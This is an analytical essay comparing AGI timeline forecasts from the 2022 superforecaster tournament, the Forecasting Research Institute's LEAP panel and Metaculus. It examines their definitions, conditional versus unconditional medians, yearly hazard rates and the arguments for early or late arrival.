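- a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- questions from many fields of expertise
- programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play

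The superforecasters' median years were 2035 for a 5% probability, 2060 for 50% and 2120 for 95%. The experts' were 2029, 2046 and 2097.

Hadshar also reports the results of putting some of the superforecasters' predictions into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, defining AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or AI that changed the world as profoundly.

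| Question or method | Superforecasters answering | Result | Probability after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests | 32 to 34 | 50% by 2060, 95% by 2120 | about 11% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 27 to 32 | 74.8% by 2100 | 25% |
| Computing power for transformative AI | 31 to 32 | 61% by 2100 | 39% |
| AGI by 2070, follow-up survey | 78 | 13% by 2070 | about 80% |

The 11% follows from assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival between 2060 and 2120. The 80% follows from assuming that the yearly chance implied for the period up to 2070, about 0.3%, continues to 2100. The follow-up answer would fit the 25% from the Bostrom question only if the yearly chance jumped to about 4% in 2070.

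These are different events, so the figures should differ somewhat. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to replace most workers. Forecasters also answered the four-test question with years instead of probabilities, and AI Impacts' respondents forecast earlier arrival in that format.

The gap between the Bostrom question and the follow-up survey is harder to explain. Interpolating the Bostrom answers gives a probability of 42% to 50% by 2070, compared with 13% in the follow-up. The follow-up's stricter wording and different respondents may each explain some of the gap. About 50 of its 78 superforecasters had not answered the Bostrom question. If most of them were deeply sceptical, they could have pulled the median down to 13% without anyone changing their mind.

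A commenter on Hadshar's post suggested that the tournament's forecasts were cautious because they predated ChatGPT. But most of the follow-up took place after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and the follow-up produced the lowest numbers.

The follow-up survey's results also contain a contradiction. The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world economic output in some year exceeds 115% of the previous record. The median superforecaster gave this a 3.8% probability by 2070. Another item asked whether output would ever grow that fast by 2100, without mentioning AI, and the median was 3%. For all experts, the figures were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The longer period includes the shorter one, so the medians could not be in this order if every respondent had been consistent. The label "transformative AI" evidently affected the answers more than the extra 30 years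 did, even among people with a record of accurate forecasting.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute set up its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The launch post lists 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP includes some staff from leading AI companies, whom AI Impacts probably under-represents. Not every panelist answers every survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

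LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expect this to happen, assuming it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a human professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

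This definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI in some respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to have a high price. But the machine has to beat people near the top of each profession, and it has to be on sale. A system that a company built and kept for internal use would not meet LEAP's definition, though it would satisfy AI Impacts' instruction to consider feasibility.

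The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

A footnote in the same post gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks may be a lower one than 90% of the tasks in every occupation. The footnote has no cost limit and does not mention the panel's agreement. The post does not reconcile the two definitions. The one in the main text is the better guide to what panelists answered, because the main text explicitly attaches the 80% to its own criteria.

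Two later waves contain no new AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the wave of May and June 2026, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the wave of June and July. For many of the questions, panelists had to assume slow or rapid progress by 2030 and forecast the consequences, so their answers do not show how likely they think either kind of progress is.

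### From conditional to unconditional dates

The experts' 2050 is a conditional median. It leaves out the 20% probability that the panel will not agree before 2100. To put that possibility back, we can multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, given that it happens before 2100)

| Year | Conditional probability | Unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|
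| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

An unconditional probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5%, which is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the published date. The unconditional forecast is also much wider. Its middle half runs from about 2042 to about 2090, compared with 2039 to 2065 for the conditional forecast.

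The post gives only a median for the superforecasters. If their curve has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

These conversions are approximate because the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists give probabilities of 95%, 80% and 50% that AGI arrives before 2100, and probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 35%, with a median of 35%. If their conditional probabilities were 50%, 70% and 30% instead, the median would be 47.5%. The institute has the individual answers, so it could calculate the exact figure.

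A related problem is that everyone's conditional date counts equally. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving this century has as much influence on the conditional median as someone who gives it 95%, even though the sceptic's date describes a scenario the sceptic considers very unlikely.

The 20% probability of arrival after 2100 comes from a single answer, so no multiplication is needed. But it is a median, so the panel's average could be considerably higher.

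### The superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The Bostrom and LEAP questions are the most comparable available, because both use the term AGI and rely on someone's judgement of whether it has arrived. In 2026 the superforecasters' answers implied a 40% probability of AGI by 2047. Extending this at the rate implied by the experts' answers gives about 44% by 2050.

| Period | 2022 | 2026 | Change in percentage points |
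|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 20.5% | about 44% | about +24 |
| Between 2050 and 2100 | 54% | about 36% | about −18 |
| After 2100 | 25% | 20% | −5 |

The median year for AGI moved about two decades earlier, from the 2070s in the 2022 forecasts to about 2054 in the 2026 forecasts. Roughly three-quarters of the probability added before 2050 came from the second half of the century, and only a quarter came from after 2100. The chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100, given that it had not arrived by 2050, was about 32% in 2022 and about 36% in 2026. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, the 2026 figures therefore give no more reason to expect it in the following 50 years than the 2022 figures did.

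This fits the wider pattern, in which medians move by decades while the probability after 2100 changes much less. But the five-point fall is too small to be good evidence of a change in opinion. About 30 people answered in 2022, so a few different respondents could have produced it. The definitions also differ. If LEAP's AGI is harder to build than an AI that would convince Bostrom, the real change of opinion was larger than the measured one in both periods.

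Using another 2022 question would also change the comparison. On the four tests, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and their probability of arrival after 2100 was about 11%. In the LEAP answers, their median differed from that by only about six years, and their probability of arrival after 2100 was nine points higher. Neither pairing shows a large fall in that probability, and the data probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

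The experts' forecasts moved in the opposite direction, with the probability of arrival by 2050 falling from 45.5% to about 40% and the probability of arrival after 2100 rising from 15% to 20%. This is weak evidence that experts became more cautious, because the two panels were so different. The 2022 figures come from at most 15 specialists at a tournament on existential risk, while LEAP draws on hundreds of people, including economists and policy researchers who may never have worked on that subject.

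LEAP has better evidence of individuals changing their minds about AI's impact. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

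The superforecasters had started lower and moved further, which is consistent with the shift in their AGI dates. In the 2022 tournament they expected advanced AI well after the experts did, but by the spring of 2026 they expected AGI slightly before the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups on 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

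### Forecasting what a panel will say

Asking about the panel's agreement gives the institute something it can score. It could convene the panelists, take a vote and compare the result with earlier forecasts, without having to settle for itself whether AGI exists. The cost is that a forecast now depends on the panel's judgement as well as on AI:

P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(agrees, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(agrees, given no AGI)

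The blogger titotal shows how much the probability of an outcome can differ from the probability that the panel will say it happened. Suppose a panelist gives an outcome a 23% probability and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, but also sees a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly declare it if it does not. The panelist should then forecast a 36% chance that the panel will say it happened. If the chance of error is 10% in either direction, the correct forecast is 28%.

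For likely events, these errors lower the forecast instead of raising it. With the same 10% error rates, a panelist who believed AGI had an 87.5% chance of arriving before 2100 should answer 80%. The published 20% for late arrival would then correspond to a actual belief of 12.5%. That error rate is probably too high for such a distant deadline, because a panel that wrongly denied AGI in 2060 would have 40 years to reconsider. Slow recognition matters more for the earlier dates. If a majority took five years to accept that AGI existed, a panelist who expected AGI in 2045 should have answered 2050.

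The institute plans to run LEAP for three years from its launch, so a forecast for 2065 concerns a panel that may not exist by then. Panelists presumably imagined a similar group of experts, just as the superforecasters in 2022 seem to have imagined that Bostrom would not age.

### The dispute over an earlier question

titotal's examples come from a dispute about LEAP's first wave. Murphy and colleagues, in the white paper that launched the panel in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario AI would outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. But panelists had not given a probability of rapid progress. They had predicted what percentage of LEAP members would choose "rapid", over "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of progress when asked at the end of 2030.

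A predicted share of votes is not a probability. In titotal's example, one person gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects the panel to recognise it unanimously if it comes. Another expects panelists to pick answers at random whatever happens. Both could answer 50% despite having very different views of AI.

Even a careful panelist would have had trouble choosing a number. A panelist might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, and give rapid progress a 23% chance. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer would be the probability-weighted average, about 36%. Under absolute-error scoring, it would be 20%. titotal doubts that many people did this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and thinks some gave the probability of rapid progress instead. The superforecaster David Mathers said he had misread the question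 this way. Panelists had to read three and a half pages of text, mostly descriptions of the scenarios.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less than that had no option that matched their view, and the ambitious baseline may have made faster progress seem more likely to everyone else.

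The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A copy of the launch post on the forum LessWrong still has the original sentence, which presents the figure as a plain probability.

The institute also defended the design. It wants questions it can score, and in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, but whose prediction of his colleagues' votes is still useful and can be scored for accuracy. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, since several pieces of evidence supported each one.

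titotal accepts that scoring is valuable and that only one of 18 questions was affected, but replies that a single answer cannot separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. His proposal is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly and add a question about the panel's verdict for scoring. This would cost panelists a little more time and remove the ambiguity.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the most serious part of the problem. It asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability, but of a vote's outcome rather than of AGI itself. Adding a direct question about AGI would show how much the two probabilities differ.

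The institute still presents the result in a way that is easy to misread. The relevant heading in its 2026 post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", omitting both the panel's agreement and the assumption that agreement comes before 2100, although the text below includes them. A reader who sees only the heading would think experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, when their answers imply a probability of about 40%.

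## The Metaculus community forecasts

Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone who registers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panelists. About 1,900 people have forecast on the site's main AGI question, which showed a median of November 2030 on 26 October 2026. That is more than two decades earlier than the unconditional median for LEAP's superforecasters. But the Metaculus question is about passing a short list of tests, and a machine could pass all of them without being able to do most jobs.

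### How the site builds a forecast

Each volunteer forecaster uses sliders to shape a probability curve for the arrival date, and can change it at any time. Forecasters earn points for accuracy, which gives them a reason to update, as the news site The Decoder explains. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curves into a pooled curve, giving more weight to recent forecasts. It displays the pooled curve's median and its lower and upper quartiles, the dates by which the probability of arrival reaches 25% and 75%.

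The two main questions cover dates up to about 2200. Forecasters can also assign probability beyond that range, and the site shows the total as one percentage that combines very late arrival with "never". This percentage is smaller than the probability after 2100 because it excludes the twenty-second century.

Participants have little incentive to get this percentage right. None of them will be alive in 2200 to receive a score, and moving one or two percentage points of probability from the distant future to the 2030s barely changes anyone's score if AGI arrives in the 2030s.

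### The tests for "weakly general" and "general" AI

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted the easier of the two questions in January 2020. It was originally about AGI without qualification, so some early reports of a Metaculus date for AGI refer to this easier standard. Under the original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system must:

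- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
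- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The question on the "first general AI system" followed in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, reproduces its criteria. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
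- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from ordinary written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a large question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each

Both questions require one integrated system that can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. Four specialised programs joined together would not count. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers can settle either question. The question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases. The official arrival date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges approve it much later.

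AI now appears to meet several items. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so school mathematics is no obstacle. Current models also look able to meet the Winograd, general-knowledge and programming items. The limit on training data may be an obstacle, because a developer who trains on much of the web can hardly prove that it contained fewer than ten SAT exams. The 75% minimum for every subject is the least certain part, since a few faulty answer keys in one subject could keep a capable system below it.

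The conversation tests are harder to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test with judges trying to unmask the machine is much more demanding. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test measures how fast a system learns, and companies that sell language models have little commercial reason to run it.

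The model car criterion probably delays the forecast date for general AI more than the other three do. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the definition too strict because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too loose because no criterion covers long projects or original scientific ideas. A system might satisfy all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A Metaculus median in the early 2030s is therefore compatible with a much later date for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task.

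The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament used a different definition from Metaculus, although 80,000 Hours treats the two as the same. The tournament's four tests included *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of the model car. The superforecasters' median of 2060 was therefore for a test with no robotics, so the two groups disagreed even more than their dates suggest.

### The medians from 2020 to October 2026

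In 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The table gives later figures from both pooled forecasts, with a dash where no figure is available.

| Date of reading | Weakly general: median | Upper quartile | General: median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | 2059 | – | – |
| February 2025 | – | – | April 2030 | April 2038 |
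| August 2025 | April 2027 | June 2030 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| About March 2026 | April 2028 | – | August 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | – | October 2032 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The 2021 figures come from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post, and the reading for about March 2026 comes from a saved Metaculus list.

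The median date for general AI changed by far the most before 2025, moving about 40 years earlier in less than five years. Sarma and colleagues describe the expected wait falling from 50 years to five. The five-year figure fits February 2025, when the median was the earliest in the table. Six months later the wait was seven years, a substantial reversal that the comparison of 50 years with five doesn't show.

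Between July and 26 October 2026, the median dates moved earlier again, by about a year for weakly general AI and about two years for general AI. Both were still several months later than at their earliest points in 2025.

Metaculus doesn't record why people change their forecasts, but recent AI results are a likely reason. Two days before the October reading, Todd reported that AI had beaten most forecasters' expectations in mathematics, programming and revenue. The October medians may already be out of date. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post from November 2026, describes many people reconsidering their timelines after a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

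The lower quartile for weakly general AI in October was 23 September 2026, a month before the reading, so slightly more than a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Those forecasts could still be right, because the official date can be earlier than the verdict, and some participants may think that an existing system qualifies. Others may not have updated old forecasts.

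### Why the dates receded while AI improved

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. The expected wait therefore grew from about 20 months to about 25, even though AI systems were improving quickly.

The passage of time can cause this without any bad news. In August 2025 the curve for weakly general AI had 25% of its probability before 9 January 2026 and, by interpolation, about 36% before late July. Suppose a forecaster agreed with the curve and learned nothing new about AI except that no qualifying system had appeared by late July. The forecaster would remove the 36% and scale the remaining 64% up to 100%. The new median would be where the old curve reached 68%, around the middle of 2029.

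The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier than that, so forecasters had become more optimistic about the period still ahead than they had been a year before. The same calculation for general AI gives a date in late 2033 or 2034, and the actual median was October 2032.

In the six months to August 2025, the median for general AI moved 27 months later, from April 2030 to July 2032. Lost time explains only part of this shift, since removing those six months from the February curve would have moved the median by about a year. The rest must reflect greater doubt among existing forecasters, or new forecasters who expected later dates and whose recent forecasts counted for more.

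Forecasters can also learn that the tests are harder to pass officially than they had assumed. Better language models bring the forecast date forward only if they make the remaining tests more likely to be passed, and a model that writes excellent code may still be unable to fit a small plastic wheel to an axle. If forecasters think the date for general AI depends mainly on robotics, further success at mathematics should hardly change their forecast, except as a sign that AI research itself will speed up.

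The gap between the two medians is a rough measure of how many years the harder tests add. It was a little over five years in August 2025, about four in July 2026 and about three in October. The longer Turing test also contributes to the gap, so the model car does not account for all of it.

### The probability of very late arrival

In February 2025, the Metaculus community forecast gave a 1.7% probability that general AI would arrive after 2199. By August 2025, that probability had fallen to 1.4%, even though the median arrival date had moved more than two years later. The probability was 2.3% in an earlier forecast, when 1,421 people had answered the question.

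The corresponding figure for weakly general AI rose from 1.5% in July 2025 to 2.3% at the end of August. In that time, the number of forecasters grew only from 1,663 to 1,674, and the median moved by less than two weeks. Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, so a few new or revised forecasts with a lot of probability beyond 2200 could have caused the rise. Differences of a percentage point between readings therefore mean very little.

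The probability of arrival after 2100 is at least the share beyond 2200 and at most the 25% that remains at the upper quartile. If the yearly chance of arrival never rises after the upper quartile, the probability after 2100 is at most about 9% for either question, based on the August 2025 curves. The true figures are probably well below that, because the curves rise steeply just before the upper quartile and are unlikely to flatten immediately after it.

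Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) has a range that ends at 2100, so it gives the probability of arrival after that year directly. In July 2025, that probability was 11.1%, with a median arrival date of June 2037 and an upper quartile of May 2059. The figure does not carry over directly to the two main questions, because they ask when AI will pass a set of tests rather than when it will transform the world.

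Only 155 people had forecast on the question by Aldred and Barnett, less than a tenth of the number for either main question. By February 2026, it had 169 forecasters and its median had moved to May 2040. No later figure for arrival after 2100 is available.

The curve for transformative AI flattens after the middle of the century. The probability that it has not arrived falls from 50% in 2037 to 25% in 2059, which means a yearly arrival chance of about 3%. It then falls to 11.1% by 2100, or about 2% a year. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2059, the forecast gives a 44% chance that it will not arrive by 2100 either. The 2023 researcher survey's HLMI curve slows similarly, but its median is later and it leaves about twice as much probability after 2100.

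The Metaculus community's median date for weakly general AI has moved earlier, and its probability of a very late arrival has fallen. In February 2021, the community gave roughly a 10% probability that it would take more than a century. By August 2025, the probability of arrival after the same date (early 2121) was between 2.3% and about 7%, assuming the yearly chance does not rise. The upper quartile moved even further, from 2059 to 2030, and most recently to 2029. By contrast, the superforecasters' probability of arrival after 2100 changed little between 2022 and 2026. Some of the Metaculus change may come from a different mix of participants, since the site does not use a fixed group of forecasters.

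### Doubters inside the community

The headline figure on Metaculus can hide disagreement, especially on yes-or-no questions, where the site shows the median forecast rather than the mean. Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) is about whether a machine will match people in an adversarial test. In October 2024, the median forecast on this question was 97.5% but the mean was 83.2%, so a minority of forecasters must have given probabilities much lower than the median.

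A year later the median was 96%. At about the same time, the pooled curve for general AI implied only about a 65% probability of arrival by 2040. The general question includes the model car, which explains some of this gap. The pooling method probably explains some too, because the date curves are averages and give doubters full weight.

### Self-selection and the community's record

80,000 Hours criticizes the Metaculus forecasts because people choose which questions to forecast, and those who choose questions about AGI may be unusually interested in AI. As with the AGI researchers in earlier surveys, that interest could reflect bias, knowledge or both.

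Self-selection can distort the probability of arrival after 2100 much more than the median date. In Etzioni's poll, a quarter of the leading researchers who replied thought superintelligence would never arrive. Suppose a fifth of a more representative group gave AGI no chance this century and the rest agreed with Metaculus. The median for general AI would move from November 2030 to about 2033, while the probability after 2100 would rise from at most about 9% to more than 20%, close to the figures from LEAP and the 2023 HLMI curve.

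Participants don't always take the AGI questions seriously. In October 2025, one of the most popular "key factors" that users had suggested for the weakly general AI question was that an AI would become a student at an arts university in Vienna. Votes on these suggestions aren't counted in the forecast, but a user who posts a joke can still submit a forecast alongside users who spend a week on a model.

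The usual reply is that the community's forecasts have generally been good, whoever makes them. 80,000 Hours accepts that Metaculus has predicted political and economic events well over short periods. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post reviewing comparisons of human and automated forecasters, reports that AI systems have come close to the community's accuracy on Metaculus questions. Professional forecasters are still more accurate than those systems.

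This record is good evidence that averaging many volunteers' forecasts works on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where participants find out whether they were wrong and the site can score them. It is much weaker evidence about AGI. The people who forecast AGI may not be the ones who earned the good record, and 80,000 Hours notes that skill at predicting current events may not carry over to something radically new. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check calibration against. If weakly general AI arrives near its median of September 2027, Metaculus will have a result for that question, but that result will be little help in judging the accuracy of any probability for the twenty-second century.

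## Why some forecasts are concentrated soon and others stretch past 2100

Metaculus forecasters and LEAP's experts have access to the same public evidence about AI, but their median forecasts for AGI are about 27 years apart. Some of the gap comes from their questions defining AGI differently. The rest comes from different beliefs about how likely AGI is to arrive in a given year if it hasn't already.

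### Two curves with nearly the same median

To find the probability that AGI has still not arrived after n years, multiply the chances of non-arrival in each year:

P(no arrival in n years) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the yearly arrival chance in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 3% chance of arriving in 2027, and the same chance in each later year if it has not already arrived. The probability that it has not arrived after n years is then 0.97ⁿ. This is 51% after 22 years and just under 50% after 23, so the median year is 2049. At the start of 2100, after 73 years, the probability is 0.97⁷³, which leaves about an 11% chance of arrival after that date.

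Another forecaster puts the chance of human-level AI arriving at 8% a year through 2032 and 1.2% a year afterwards. The probability that it has not arrived is 0.92⁶, or 61%, after the six years at 8%, and 50% after another 16 years at 1.2%, so the median falls at the end of 2048. After the remaining 51 years of the century, the probability is still 27%.

| Probability of arrival by the end of | 3% every year | 8% through 2032, then 1.2% |
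|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 17% | 39% |
| 2048 | 49% | 50% |
| 2075 | 78% | 64% |
| 2099 | 89% | 73% |

The two-stage forecaster gives AGI a much higher chance of arriving by 2032 than the steady forecaster does, but a much lower chance of arriving by 2100. If AGI hasn't arrived by the median year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2100 is about 22% on the steady curve and 54% on the two-stage curve. Since there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after the median year or not at all, the overall probability left after 2100 is half of those figures, or about 11% and 27%.

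The published forecasts imply very different yearly chances:

| Forecast | Average yearly chance before the median | Average yearly chance after the median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI, October 2026 | about 16% | about 11% (to 2036) |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, 2023 | about 3% | about 1.4% (to 2110) |
| LEAP experts, AGI, 2026 | about 2.2% | about 2.1% (to 2100) |

The LEAP experts' forecast is close to a constant 2.2% chance of arrival each year from the spring of 2026, which would give both their unconditional median of about 2057 and their 20% probability of arrival after 2100. In the HLMI curve, the yearly chance falls by half after the median, although a pooled curve can slow in this way merely because its respondents disagree. The Metaculus curve is concentrated soon because its yearly chances start so high that little probability is left by the late 2030s.

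### Reasons to expect arrival soon

People who expect AGI soon usually start from measurable trends. METR, for example, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the longest tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the record on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

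From there, the record would reach eight hours in fewer than one and a half doublings. LEAP's median expert expected that by 2030, which would mean a doubling roughly every three years. Someone who expects early arrival can fairly ask why progress should slow that much. The usual answer is that success on well-specified software tasks may not carry over to work with vague goals and no automatic check, and we can't determine whether it will from a trend in task length.

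Sarma and colleagues think some of the trends behind early forecasts have predictive value. They cite the growth in computing power, the money investors have at stake, and scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it). They also report that some leaders of frontier AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

The argument that AI will speed up AI research does the most to explain why some forecasts are narrow as well as early. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs another 20 years of research at today's pace, but could need 60. At a constant pace, those two guesses are 40 years apart. If AI doubles the pace of research every three years, the smaller amount of work takes about seven and a half years and the larger just under twelve. The dates now differ by only about four years, even though the forecaster is just as unsure how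 much work remains.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that help build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26.2% thought such systems already existed and another 21.4% expected them within two years. AI Impacts' respondents seemed much more doubtful in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, their median probability that AI could do the job of an AI researcher was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. The two surveys' questions differ a good deal, since AI could speed up research long before it could replace a researcher.

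In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an "intelligence explosion", which begins with AI systems doing nearly all research and development. 80,000 Hours summarises the answers as about a 50% chance of an explosion after machines can do every task. That would be too late to make HLMI arrive sooner. The case for early arrival depends on less capable systems speeding up research considerably before then.

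The main objection is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI made half of all research work instantaneous but experiments on scarce chips still took up the other half, research would go only twice as fast. For research speed to keep doubling, AI would have to keep relieving whatever holds research back, including the supply of chips. People who expect early arrival reply that better ideas can reduce the number of experiments needed. The disagreement is largely about how far researchers can substitute thinking for computing power, and none of the timeline surveys includes a question about that.

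Companies are spending more on AI each year, which pays for larger training runs and attracts more researchers. LEAP panelists disagree about what this spending means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth wave and includes panelists' written explanations. Some panelists attribute high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others predict that AI agents will let companies earn far more without hiring more people.

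Panelists who see a bubble and those who believe in agents sometimes gave similar forecasts for the next few years, but their beliefs have quite different implications for the 2040s. Those who see a bubble presumably expect a crash to hold AI back later, while those who believe in agents expect revenue from agents to pay for the next round of data centres.

80,000 Hours also cites an early forecast by Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record. In 2023 the group put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, using a definition that 80,000 Hours equates with the one used by Metaculus. Spread evenly over seven years, that is a 4% to 5% chance each year. 80,000 Hours sees the same self-selection in this group as on Metaculus. A comment on the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* raises a similar doubt about the dates that AI safety leaders give.

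### Reasons to expect a long wait

A sceptic can accept every trend above and still expect a long wait, because the inputs to AI cannot keep growing at recent rates. If spending on AI grew by 70% a year and the economy by 3%, AI spending would go from 1% of the economy to all of it in a little over nine years. Spending growth must therefore slow, and progress will presumably slow with it unless researchers find more efficient methods.

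Such a slowdown can turn a modest disagreement about difficulty into a gap of decades between forecasts. Suppose that each calendar year from 2027 through 2032 brings as much progress as five ordinary years, and that each later year brings only one. If AGI needs 25 ordinary years of progress, it arrives at the end of 2031. If it needs 100, the fast period supplies 30 and the other 70 last until the end of 2102. Two forecasters who differ by a factor of four on how much progress AGI needs would therefore give dates 71 years apart.

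Many researchers doubt that scaling up current AI systems will produce AGI. In a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. More than 60% thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic.

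*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, argues, for example, that AI models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text. It says researchers have worked on this problem for years with plenty of data and computing power, so more of either would not solve it. If several such problems remain, each could take decades, and forecasters have no trend they can use to predict when the necessary discoveries will come.

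But forecasters who think AGI requires a new idea may still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. The two shares total 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents gave both answers. Those researchers presumably expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps with the help of AI. Thinking that ideas are missing is therefore a reason to assign a higher probability to arrival after 2100 only if those ideas also seem hard to find.

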